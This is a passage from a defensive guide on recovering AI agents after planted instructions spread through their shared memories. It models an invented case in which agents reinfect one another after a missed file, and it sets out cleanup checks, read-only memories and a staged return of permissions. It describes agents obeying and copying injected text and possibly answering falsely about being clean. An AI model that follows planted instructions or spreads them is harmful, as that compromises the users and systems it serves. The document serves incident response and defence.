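| Users of the sales and support memories | 18 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Users of the planning memory | 22 | 22 | 3 | 25 |

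Searching only for the skill would have missed 16 of the 22 agents. The other 28 agents share no memory with those 22, but staff should still check whether any received messages or files from them.

Suppose staff rebuild 24 memories but miss the planning memory, then put all the agents back to work on Monday with sharing switched on. Each agent reads its memories once every morning and then copies the line wherever it can.

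| Day | What happens | Agents with the line again |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Five agents read the planning memory, and one copies the line into the sales memory | 5 |
| Tuesday | The other eight users of the sales memory read it, and one copies it into the support memory | 13 |
| Wednesday | The other five users of the support memory read it | 18 |

By Wednesday, one missed file has brought the instructions back to 18 of the 22 agents. The other four, which had the skill originally but shared no memory, are still clean. Real agents would not follow the line every time, so the spread would probably be slower and less complete.

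Even careful staff are quite likely to miss a file. If they have a 98% chance of cleaning each of the 25 memories properly, independently of the others, the chance that all 25 are clean is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that they miss at least one.

The company can limit the damage by keeping the shared memories read-only for the first week. The five users of the planning memory would still pick up the planted line, but none could pass it to the sales group through shared memory. The company would then have fewer copies to find in a daily search of all memories. The search should also look for reworded versions, since an agent may summarize the line when saving it.

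### Evidence for returning the agents to work

An agent's statement that it is clean is not good evidence, because the planted instructions may influence its answer. Matsuoka distinguishes between an agent that recognizes or refuses an attack and an outside program that blocks the action. If the model or the text it reads is compromised, only the outside block or a recovery without loss is still reliable evidence.

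Before an agent returns to work, its owner should be able to show that:

- somebody has reset every item on the cleaning list and recorded the source of each replacement
- the installed files match their approved hashes, and no unexplained job, hook, key or startup line remains
- the services refuse the old credentials
- no removed item has returned after restarts, memory summaries, synchronization, a test restore from backup and contact with other agents
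- a program outside the model blocks forbidden test actions, such as sending a decoy key to an outside address or deleting a dummy backup

The fourth condition needs the most testing, because each event can bring back a different leftover. A restart can run a hook that the cleanup missed, and synchronization can copy an old memory from a laptop that was off during the cleanup. Staff should test these events while the agents are still isolated, using harmless stand-ins for outside services.

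Staff can then restore the agents' permissions in stages. A cautious order is to let the agents work first on local files without a network connection, then contact approved addresses, and later exchange messages and write to shared memory. Access to money, production systems or other consequential services should come last. Agents that share a memory should return as a group, after staff have cleaned every agent and the memory.

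If a removed item reappears, staff should isolate the whole group again and find out where the item came from before deleting it a second time. In the invented case, deleting the line from the sales memory on Tuesday would have failed, because the planning memory could have supplied it again the next morning.
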